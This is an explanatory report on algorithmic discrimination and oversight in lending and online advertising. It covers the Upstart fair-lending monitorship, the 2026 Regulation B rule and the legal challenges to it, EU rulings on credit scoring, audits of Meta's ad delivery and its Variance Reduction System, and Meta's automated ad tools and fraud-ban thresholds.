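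Before the tests started, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admissions-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

The monitor, made up of the law firm and two groups of analysts, looked for close proxies, meaning inputs that predict default solely or largely because they correlate with race, sex or another protected characteristic. It found no evidence of any, but it could test only individual inputs, and a machine learning model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy.

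The monitor also compared approval rates, using a figure called the adverse impact ratio:

ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.85. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The monitor investigated any ratio below 0.90 that was unlikely to be due to chance. It did not adjust for income or credit history at this stage, because a lender might be able to use such legitimate factors in a way that produces a smaller gap. The actual ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Interest rates also differed between some groups, but not by enough for the monitor to investigate further.

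A gap between groups does not by itself break the law. Under the disparate impact test the monitor used, the lender has to show that its model serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the remaining issue is whether a less discriminatory model would serve the same need. The monitor searched for one by changing the model's settings and trying different combinations of inputs. An alternative model had to perform about as well as the existing one without creating a significant new gap for another group.

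Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third report in the series, concentrated on two candidates:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Extra error on Upstart's own measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
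| Expected profit for banks and investors | About 3.6% less | About 12.2% less |

The monitor thought Model 2 was probably a workable replacement. It identified defaulters as well as the existing model did, which suggests that most of its extra error came from predicting who would repay early. With Model 2, Upstart would have earned more in fees because more people would have taken loans, while the banks and investors that fund the loans might have earned less. But the profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, and the monitor found that all three models, including the existing one, overpredicted defaults.

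Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Suppose the existing model's error averages 100 points but varies between 90 and 110 from one batch of loans to another, and a fairer model's error is 5 points higher on every batch. Upstart compared models on the same loans, so it would conclude that the fairer model is less accurate. The monitor compared a fairer model's average error with the existing model's normal range, so it would conclude that the two perform comparably, because 105 is between 90 and 110. Upstart argued that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably inaccurate, and that its business depends on accuracy because banks and investors can take their money elsewhere.

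A slight drop in a model's performance on every batch matters if it persists, but the monitor had some evidence that it might not. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and some information from the later loans had leaked into the design of the fairer model. It also covered only people Upstart had approved, so it is weak evidence about everyone else.

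Upstart's standard is hard for any fairer model to meet, because developers tune the existing model to score as well as possible on the same measure used for the comparison. The monitor warned that lenders applying such a standard strictly would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, but it accepted that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations and said that its own search method could reduce gaps substantially. The monitor did not verify this. It also could not ask Upstart to adopt Model 2, because Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished.

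A lawyer for the Legal Defense Fund said in a joint announcement, *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2024), that the outcome showed the need for more guidance from regulators. Federal regulators have since moved toward giving less guidance.

### The federal rule of April 2026

From 1977, Regulation B said that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact even if it did not mean to discriminate. The CFPB removed this statement in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). A lender can still break the rules by designing or applying a neutral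 input as a proxy with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. A lender that chose a college's default rate as an input purely because it predicted repayment would probably not be doing this.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that have had difficulty getting credit. Companies can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for one. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitorship, with lower interest rates for traditionally disadvantaged applicants.

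The CFPB cited a 2025 executive order that tells agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but its legal argument concerns the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and according to KPMG (2026), the bureau concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. In its proposal, the bureau had also pointed out that the Act lacks phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule*, 2025). Such wording appears in the main US law on employment discrimination, which allows disparate-impact claims. The bureau considered the text clear enough that it did not need to weigh the Act's purpose.

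Two nonprofit organisations and two consultancies that test lending models sued in Washington in May. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it extended the Act to race in 1976. They add that Congress left the effects test in place for decades and did not pass bills to restrict it in 1995 and 1997.

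The link to *Griggs* is good evidence of what Congress intended, because a Senate report on the 1976 law cites the case. It is weaker evidence of what the text means, because the plaintiffs quote the Court's explanation rather than the part of the employment law that mentions adverse effects. The failed bills are weak evidence because bills fail for many reasons. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The suit therefore depends largely on whether "on the basis of" refers to consequences. The federal appeals court in Washington expressly left the issue open in 2006, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

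The plaintiffs also object to how the bureau made the rule, including a comment period of only 32 days that ran over Thanksgiving. One plaintiff, the consultancy BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship. Both consultancies say they have lost work because lenders now need less testing.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups brought a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) is a press release about the case for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. The plaintiffs argue that the old rule barred practices with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, and that such discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in AI-based products. They also challenge the limits on special purpose credit and a narrower ban on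 discouraging people from applying.

### State laws that still cover effects

The new rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages and other home loans, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law now matters much more.

NCLC lists Illinois, California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. The Illinois Human Rights Act has an article on financial credit. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. Maryland strengthened its housing law on discriminatory effects in May 2026. State courts do not have to follow the CFPB's reading of the federal Act when interpreting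 state law. An applicant in a state with a credit discrimination law may still be unable to bring a claim over discriminatory effects, because how far the law covers them can depend on state regulations and court decisions.

State officials can also get lenders to make changes without waiting for an applicant to sue, as Massachusetts did when its settlement with Earnest required the company to test its models every year. A national lender could test one model to the strictest state's standard or use different models in different states. With different models, two applicants with the same finances could get different decisions because of where they live.

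### Europe: the right to an explanation

The UK has relaxed the general ban on significant automated decisions, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps it, with exceptions such as when a person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. Credit bureaus argued that these rules did not apply to them because they only supply a score and the lender makes the decision.

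The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and, in general terms, how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The court did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score, which leaves room for dispute where staff also consider other information.

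In February 2025 the court ruled on what information people are entitled to, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough. The company could instead explain how different data would have changed the result. For the applicant in the first Shapley example, it would say that removing either problem would have led to approval. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

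The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Developers will have to check their data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Lenders will have to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves the date to 2 December 2027.

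### What one applicant cannot see

Finding a pattern in credit decisions requires many decisions and some information about the applicants. US mortgage lenders have to report individual applications, including applicants' race, and much of this data is public. The CFPB has set a compliance date of 1 January 2028 for a similar requirement on small-business loans. No equivalent exists for personal loans, car loans, credit cards or student loans, and lenders generally may not ask applicants for these about their race, so testers have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. The Upstart monitor could not do this reliably enough for Native American applicants, so it did not assess gaps for them.

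The lender in the earlier example approved 34% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants. Each Black applicant it refused would receive a notice, and every notice could give accurate reasons. But an applicant could not tell from their own notice that the lender refused Black applicants more often than White applicants, or that a slightly different model might have approved their application.

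## How advertising platforms choose who sees an advert, and how outsiders test the choice

People who never see a job advert usually don't know it existed, so most of the public evidence about ad delivery comes from researchers who buy adverts and count who sees them. Much of this evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which agreed in 2022 to change its delivery system to settle a US housing discrimination case.

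### The auction behind each advert

Each time a user's feed has room for an advert, Meta's software runs an auction among all the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is the amount of money the advertiser offers for each response it wants, such as a click or a completed form. The estimated action rate is a model's estimate of the chance that this user will respond. The quality score rates the advert's content, such as its image and text. The advert with the highest total value wins the space.

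Suppose an employer bids $10 per job application, and the model estimates a 3% chance that Anna will apply and a 2% chance that Ben will. Ignoring quality, the advert is worth $0.30 when shown to Anna and $0.20 when shown to Ben. If the best rival advert is worth $0.25 for both, Anna sees the job advert and Ben sees the rival. Ben is two thirds as likely to apply as Anna, but he won't see the job advert at all until an estimate, a bid or the competition changes. Adding a quality score of $0.06 would raise the two values to $0.36 and $0.26, and both would then see the job advert.

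Meta's software usually chooses the $10 bid. Advertisers give Meta a budget, and the software bids for each user on their behalf without disclosing the individual bids. Meta's models therefore determine every term in the formula.

The same effect can skew an advert's whole audience. In the example, the advert beats its rival whenever the estimated chance of a response is above 2.5%. Suppose the estimates for men and women each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points:

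| Average estimate for men | Average estimate for women | Men who see the advert | Women who see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.6% | 2.4% | 58% | 42% |
| 2.75% | 2.25% | 69% | 31% |
| 3.0% | 2.0% | 84% | 16% |

The model can produce different average estimates by sex or race without data on either, because it learns from past behaviour, including that of similar users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, give the example of for-profit colleges, which have long aimed their marketing at racial minorities. A Black user may get a higher estimate for such a college's advert because other Black users have responded to similar adverts.

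Competition between advertisers can skew an advert's audience even when the platform estimates that people are equally likely to respond. If Anna and Ben each have an estimated 3% chance of applying for a job, showing the advert to either of them is worth $0.30 to the employer. A cosmetics company that values Anna's attention at $0.35 will outbid the employer for her, so only Ben will see the job advert.

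### Paired adverts

An advert with a 70% male audience is weak evidence about the platform's models, because rivals may have outbid the advertiser for women, or more men may have been online that day. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran paired adverts under the same conditions and compared their audiences. Competition and time of day affect both adverts, so a consistent difference between their audiences suggests that the platform treats their content differently.

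Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, according to Brody (2025) in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. With the same targeting, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. These figures predate Meta's changes to its delivery system, so they don't show how it works now.

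A platform can defend a mostly male audience for lumber job adverts by saying that fewer women are qualified for the work or interested in it. In a 2021 study, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann weakened this defence. They paired adverts for jobs that required the same qualifications but came from employers with different ratios of men to women. If the audiences differ in the same way as the workforces, a difference in qualifications cannot be the reason. They ran the same adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn and found a statistically significant gender skew only on Facebook. LinkedIn's result doesn't prove that its delivery was neutral, but it suggests that platforms can sell adverts this way without a large skew.

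France's rights defender, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated indirectly by sex. The campaign group Global Witness and two French women's organisations had brought the complaint. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact, so the authority did not need to find that Meta intended the result. Meta rejected the decision. The authority can make and publish recommendations, but it cannot fine a company.

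### Testing adverts for real colleges

Race is harder to test than sex because Meta neither lets advertisers target by race nor reports the race of the people who saw an advert. For their 2024 audit of college adverts, Imana and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build a list of White voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They uploaded the list to Meta, which reports how often an advert appears in each region, so they could work out the racial split from the location figures.

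They then paired for-profit colleges, whose students are more often Black, with public colleges whose students are more often White. Both colleges in each pair offered online, part-time degrees and admitted roughly half or more of their applicants, which limited the effect of users' locations and school records.

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
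| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

With neutral images, Meta showed adverts for the for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the researchers used the kinds of images the colleges use in practice. They also tested adverts for three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action from the US Department of Education over predatory practices, and Black users again made up a larger share of the audience than they did for public colleges.

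Some of the difference could still come from users knowing a college's name or knowing people who went there. The researchers tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and choosing users at random from a state with no particular link to the colleges tested. The test is good evidence that the skew exists, but it covered too few colleges to be more than weak evidence of how common the skew is.

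Uneven delivery can also harm the people who see an advert, not only those who miss it. A woman who never sees an advert for a lumber job loses an opportunity, while a Black user who keeps seeing adverts for a predatory college may be worse off for having seen them. Equal exposure would address both problems, but an auditor who only looked for groups that an advert missed would overlook the second.

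### What the 2022 settlement required

The US housing department filed a complaint about Facebook's housing adverts in 2018 and charged the company with discrimination in 2019. The Department of Justice took over the case, sued in June 2022 and filed a settlement with the company the same day. The suit was the Justice Department's first algorithmic discrimination case under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*.

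Under the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also gave up a tool that let housing advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. Such restrictions limit only the advertisers' choices, so Meta also had to build a system to change how the platform itself chooses who sees an advert. This system, which Meta calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS), compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it.

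The comparison starts with the eligible audience, which consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system weights each of them by how many adverts they saw in that time. For a group g, such as women:

eligible ratio = adverts shown to eligible users in g / adverts shown to all eligible users

delivery ratio = showings of this advert to g / all showings of this advert

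variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Each showing of an advert is called an impression. The variance is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the advert to match the baseline. The following example uses the settlement's four racial categories:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
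| Black | 15% | 23% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| White | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The differences add up to 16 points, so the variance is 8%.

Because of the weighting, the target may not be an even split, even when equal numbers of men and women are eligible. Suppose 100 men saw 10 adverts each and 100 women saw 30 each. The baseline would be 1,000 impressions for men and 3,000 for women, so a housing advert that gave three quarters of its impressions to women would get a perfect score of zero. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that fairness goals should not depend on past delivery in this way. But the weighting does account for some people spending far more time on the platform and so having more chances to see any advert.

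Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and where they live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a user with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The odds that the user is Black are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Meta uses a 50% threshold, so it would count the user as Black. It then adds random noise to the totals for each group to protect individuals' privacy.

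### How the system changes who wins

The VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid in the auction. In the earlier example, Anna sees the job advert and Ben does not. If the system multiplies the bid for Ben by 1.3, the advert is worth $10 × 1.3 × 2% = $0.26 for him and beats the $0.25 rival. The system can instead narrow the gap by multiplying the bid for Anna by 0.8. The advert is then worth $0.24 for her and loses, so neither of them sees it.

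A machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid, using the latest measurement of the advert's variance and a set of numbers summarising the user. It isn't given the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. Advertisers cannot see the adjustments or what they cost.

Meta (2023) said it would apply the system to job and credit adverts as well as the housing adverts covered by the settlement. It later planned to include adverts for insurance and other financial products from January 2025. The system still did not cover adverts for colleges.

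### The compliance figures

The Justice Department and Meta set targets for coverage, meaning the share of housing adverts with a variance below 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) has these figures for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024:

| Measure | Target | Achieved |
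|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also beat all four slightly lower targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions. Even so, about one in seven of the larger housing adverts had a racial variance above 10%.

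Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used totals that Meta had supplied for each advert. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but is much weaker evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found, for example, that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for estimating race. It concluded that none of the problems it noticed was large enough to affect compliance.

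Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the department's consent. The agreement allowed Guidehouse to ask for more information. If Meta refused and talks failed, the department and Meta had to take the dispute to court, though Guidehouse could not do so itself. Guidehouse's task was only to check the agreed measures. As Imana and colleagues point out, it ran no test adverts and received no information on costs.

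### What the agreed measures leave out

An advert can meet the targets while reaching very few people in one group, because the measures count impressions. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an algorithm shows an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each group gets 100 impressions, so the variance from an even baseline is zero. Counting reach, the number of different people who see the advert, would reveal the difference.

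Coverage also counts every advert equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could in principle meet the target with small adverts, without correcting the largest ones. The researchers estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political adverts, since Meta publishes spending and audience figures for those. If the 19% of adverts that may exceed the 10% limit for race were the largest ones, they would account for 79% of all impressions. The researchers didn't find that Meta had done this, and housing adverts may have a different range of sizes. Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of adverts that met the limit with those that did not.

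Ebadolahi adds that the system ignores other protected characteristics, such as disability, and combinations of characteristics. For example, an eligible audience might be split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. An advert shown only to Black women and White men, in equal numbers, would have no variance by race or sex, even though no Black men or White women would see it.

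### A test with the system on and off

To test what the VRS did in practice, Imana and colleagues compared the same adverts with and without it. They couldn't run housing adverts without the VRS, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, so they took six adverts for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and financial services, and ran each both normally and declared as a housing advert. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the copies in a pair went to separate but similar audiences so that they would not compete with each other. With three repetitions, and separate tests for race and sex, this made 36 pairs.

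With the system, racial variance fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already under 5% without the system in 15 of the other 18 pairs.

The main weakness is the baseline. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts that had the system switched on. That assumes the system was working as intended, which is partly what they were testing. The results show that the system pulled very different adverts towards a similar racial mix, but they can't independently confirm that Meta had chosen the right mix.

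The system also cut the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. For the hair product, whose advert normally reached more Black users and more women, the researchers made six comparisons by race or sex. In four of them, both groups saw less of the advert with the system on. Researchers call this levelling down, because the gap narrows but the group that was missing out gains nothing.

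Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method. They divided a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women and ran a separate campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money, so the loss of reach was not inevitable. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. It would also have to sort individual users by estimated race, whereas the settlement describes a proposal by Meta to use these estimates only for measuring totals. This would give users less privacy, and it may be harder to defend legally because it treats people differently by race.

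The system changed the audience less for job and credit adverts than for housing adverts. Without it, 60% to 65% of the audience for the hair product advert was Black. Declaring the advert as a housing advert reduced this to 43% or 44%, but declaring it as a job or credit advert reduced it only to between 55% and 60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test covered one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta ran a weaker version of the system where no agreement required the company to meet a target.

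### When court oversight ended

The settlement ran for four years, until 27 June 2026. Prosecutors confirmed the end date in Blain, Kennedy and Poscablo (2023), *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl*. Under the agreement, the court's power to enforce it ended on that date. Meta's duty to meet the targets and have a reviewer check them also ended then.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly what happened next, so it is unclear whether the VRS still runs, or with what targets. Public updates had stopped well before the deadline. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. In January 2026 the prosecutors' page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), had not changed for a year.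 Meta still owed a compliance report every four months, so there may be later, unpublished reviews.

Some of the limits on advertisers seem to have outlasted the settlement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that logs changes to companies' policies, recorded a small edit in September 2026 to Meta's page on housing, job and financial adverts. So advertisers were probably still declaring these adverts, but the page isn't evidence that Meta still adjusts the bids.

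Outsiders could check whether Meta's system is still working by repeating the paired test, which compares an advert declared as housing with an undeclared copy. Each pair costs $40 in advertising, so all 36 would cost $1,440. If the two adverts reached the same mix of people, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it considerably.

The federal government's promise not to sue Meta over the same practices also lasted only as long as the settlement. The government could therefore bring a new case over more recent adverts, but this seems unlikely while the administration is trying to eliminate disparate-impact liability.

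### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a local court in Washington, DC, on 11 February 2025. The group alleges that Meta steers adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users and adverts for public colleges towards White users, as Imana and colleagues had found the year before. Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, calls the suit the first to challenge discrimination by Meta in education adverts. It relies on the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws, so the federal retreat on disparate impact does not directly affect it.

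In its human rights claim, the group argues that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations, businesses that must serve everyone without discrimination. It says adverts are part of the service, so a user who gets worse adverts because of race receives a worse service. The group alleges both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Under the District's law, a breach of the human rights act is automatically also an unfair trade practice.

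The consumer protection claim also rests separately on what Meta tells its users. Meta says it shows people the adverts most relevant to them as individuals. The group argues that if Meta actually relies on racial stereotypes, this description is misleading, and so is Meta's failure to mention the racial differences. The claim could succeed on this basis even if a court found the differences themselves lawful.

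Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge refused on every count on 24 July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025). At that stage, a court decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if the allegations were true. The case still appears to be pending, with no ruling yet on whether Meta did what the group alleges.

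Brody summarises Meta's defence as a claim that it shows people the adverts most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale. The relevance argument is serious, because if people in one group really respond more often to an advert, showing it to them more benefits both them and the advertiser. But the model bases its estimates on responses to past marketing, and for-profit colleges aimed much of their marketing at Black people, so a higher response rate may partly reflect who saw the earlier adverts.

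The second part of the defence is weaker. Imana and colleagues found a skew in the same direction in each set of college adverts they tested, and a consistent skew won't cancel out as the number of adverts grows. Even if it did, extra adverts for one kind of opportunity wouldn't necessarily make up for missing another. Brody cites a 1950 Supreme Court case about segregated railway dining, in which the railway said it had provided for Black passengers in proportion to demand. The Court replied that this was "no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service". The comparison has limits, because that case concerned a federal transport law, and a user who misses a college's advert can still find the college and apply.

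If the case goes to trial, the group's lawyers may get Meta's own response estimates for individual users, which no auditor has had. They could then check whether Black and White users with similar interests received different estimates for the same college, or whether the difference arose later, from the bids and the competition.

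## Automatic campaigns, advert screening and individual prices

Besides choosing who sees an advert, software now writes adverts, spends advertisers' budgets and flags advertisers that look fraudulent. Online shops also use it to set prices, sometimes showing two people different prices for the same item.

### Campaigns that run themselves

Advantage+ is Meta's name for tools that choose an advert's audience, placement, budget and content. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some material, and the software decides who sees which version, where and at what price. Google's Performance Max does a similar job across Google services such as search and YouTube.

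Advertisers can describe the customers they want, but Meta's software by default treats most of the description as a suggestion. Only location and minimum age are firm limits, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. In 2025 the software could also spend up to 5% of a budget on placements that the advertiser had excluded.

The software tests versions of an advert against each other and spends more on the ones that get the best response. Suppose 1% of people click on an honest version and 2% click on an exaggerated one. Unless another part of the system penalises false claims, most of the budget will go to the exaggerated version.

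The journalist Jeff Horwitz tried the tools in November 2025 with a test advert for an investment paying 10% a week. Advantage+ suggested ten new versions, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", with an option to approve all ten at once and let the software find the best. Horwitz declined because some new claims broke Reuters' rule against false statements, but the original advert ran and reached more than 20,000 people. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes Horwitz's account.

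Ordinary brands have had different problems. AdExchanger's *Meta's Slop Problem; What's A Media Buyer To Do?* describes an advert for the outdoor retailer REI that showed a bicycle with two handlebars, and one for a women's networking group that featured a man. A Meta spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which make advertisers responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. An advertiser can reasonably check ten versions of an advert, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has talked about generating 4,000, which few small businesses could check.

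Advertising platforms sometimes change adverts without the advertiser asking. Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for developers, lists separate settings for changes such as AI-generated stickers and text added over images. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), an agency executive said that many such changes are on by default and that Meta sometimes applies new ones to adverts already running. Several agencies also described a bug that switched the settings back on, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. An advertiser who checked everything at launch could therefore still run an advert that nobody had approved. Brands said Google had largely avoided the worst of these failures, although its Performance Max also crops and rewrites adverts.

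The clothing brand Snag Tights asked Meta to stop testing AI content in its adverts. Marketing Brew (2026) reports that Meta did so for Snag's account, and also found that some advertisers had unintentionally paid for AI tests. Glossy reports that Meta told Snag it had turned the feature off for all advertisers.

After a campaign, an advertiser can see how it performed but may not learn why. The marketing agency Brainlabs warned that AI-made adverts may improve results while Meta keeps the lessons (Rijo, 2026, *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*). Chance can also make one version look better than it is. Suppose the software shows ten versions to 1,000 people each, and every version has a true click rate of 1%. The average version gets 10 clicks, but the luckiest will typically get about 15. An advertiser who saw only those two figures might conclude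 that the winning version was 50% better than average, but its click rate would fall back to about 1% when shown to new people.

According to Social Media Today's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, Meta analyzed more than a million campaigns and found that advertisers received an average of $4.13 in revenue for each dollar spent, up 25% since 2022. Better AI targeting may explain some of the rise, but the average cannot show how much.

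In June 2026 Meta announced a tool that identifies which adverts are working, generates new ones and tests them. The company is also developing AI agents, starting with large advertisers, according to Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry*. Jeff Eisenfeld, who works at a media agency, told the trade magazine Ad Age that a sudden jump in performance could mean a very effective purchase or a fault in the measurements. An agent that cannot tell the difference might respond to a fault by spending more.

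### How certain Meta must be before it bans an advertiser

Meta's software also estimates the chance that each advertiser is committing fraud. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put that chance at 95% or more. In an invented example, the software assesses 600 suspicious advertisers. It gives 100 a 97% chance of being fraudsters, 200 an 80% chance and 300 a 50% chance, and all the estimates are accurate.

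| Ban at or above | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Fraudsters still advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 3 | 310 |
| 75% | 257 | 43 | 150 |
| 50% | 407 | 193 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 75% stops another 160 fraudsters but also bans another 40 honest businesses. As with the lender's cut-off, the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

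Among advertisers with a 95% chance of being fraudsters, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest business. A threshold of 95% therefore minimises harm only if one wrongful ban does as much harm as letting 19 fraudsters keep advertising. That assumption is hard to justify for investment scams, which can take a victim's savings, although a wrongful ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook for customers.

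A banned business can also object more easily than a defrauded user. The business knows it has been banned and can complain to Meta, but the user has no way of knowing that Meta had estimated the chance of fraud at 80%.

Below the threshold, Meta still charged likely fraudsters more, through what the documents call penalty bids. Suppose a scam advert is worth $0.30 in the auction, the best rival is worth $0.25, and the winner pays just enough to beat the rival. A penalty of $0.10 raises the scammer's price to $0.35, so the scammer loses. With a penalty of $0.04, the scammer still wins and pays Meta $0.29 instead of $0.25. Penalties therefore remove the least profitable scams first, and Meta earns more from each scam advert that still wins. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to reduce scam advertising, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue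 overall.

Revenue also limited how many advertisers Meta's staff could ban. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk, so the limit was about 4% of that revenue. Honest adverts blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit, giving the team another reason to act only when it was nearly certain. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

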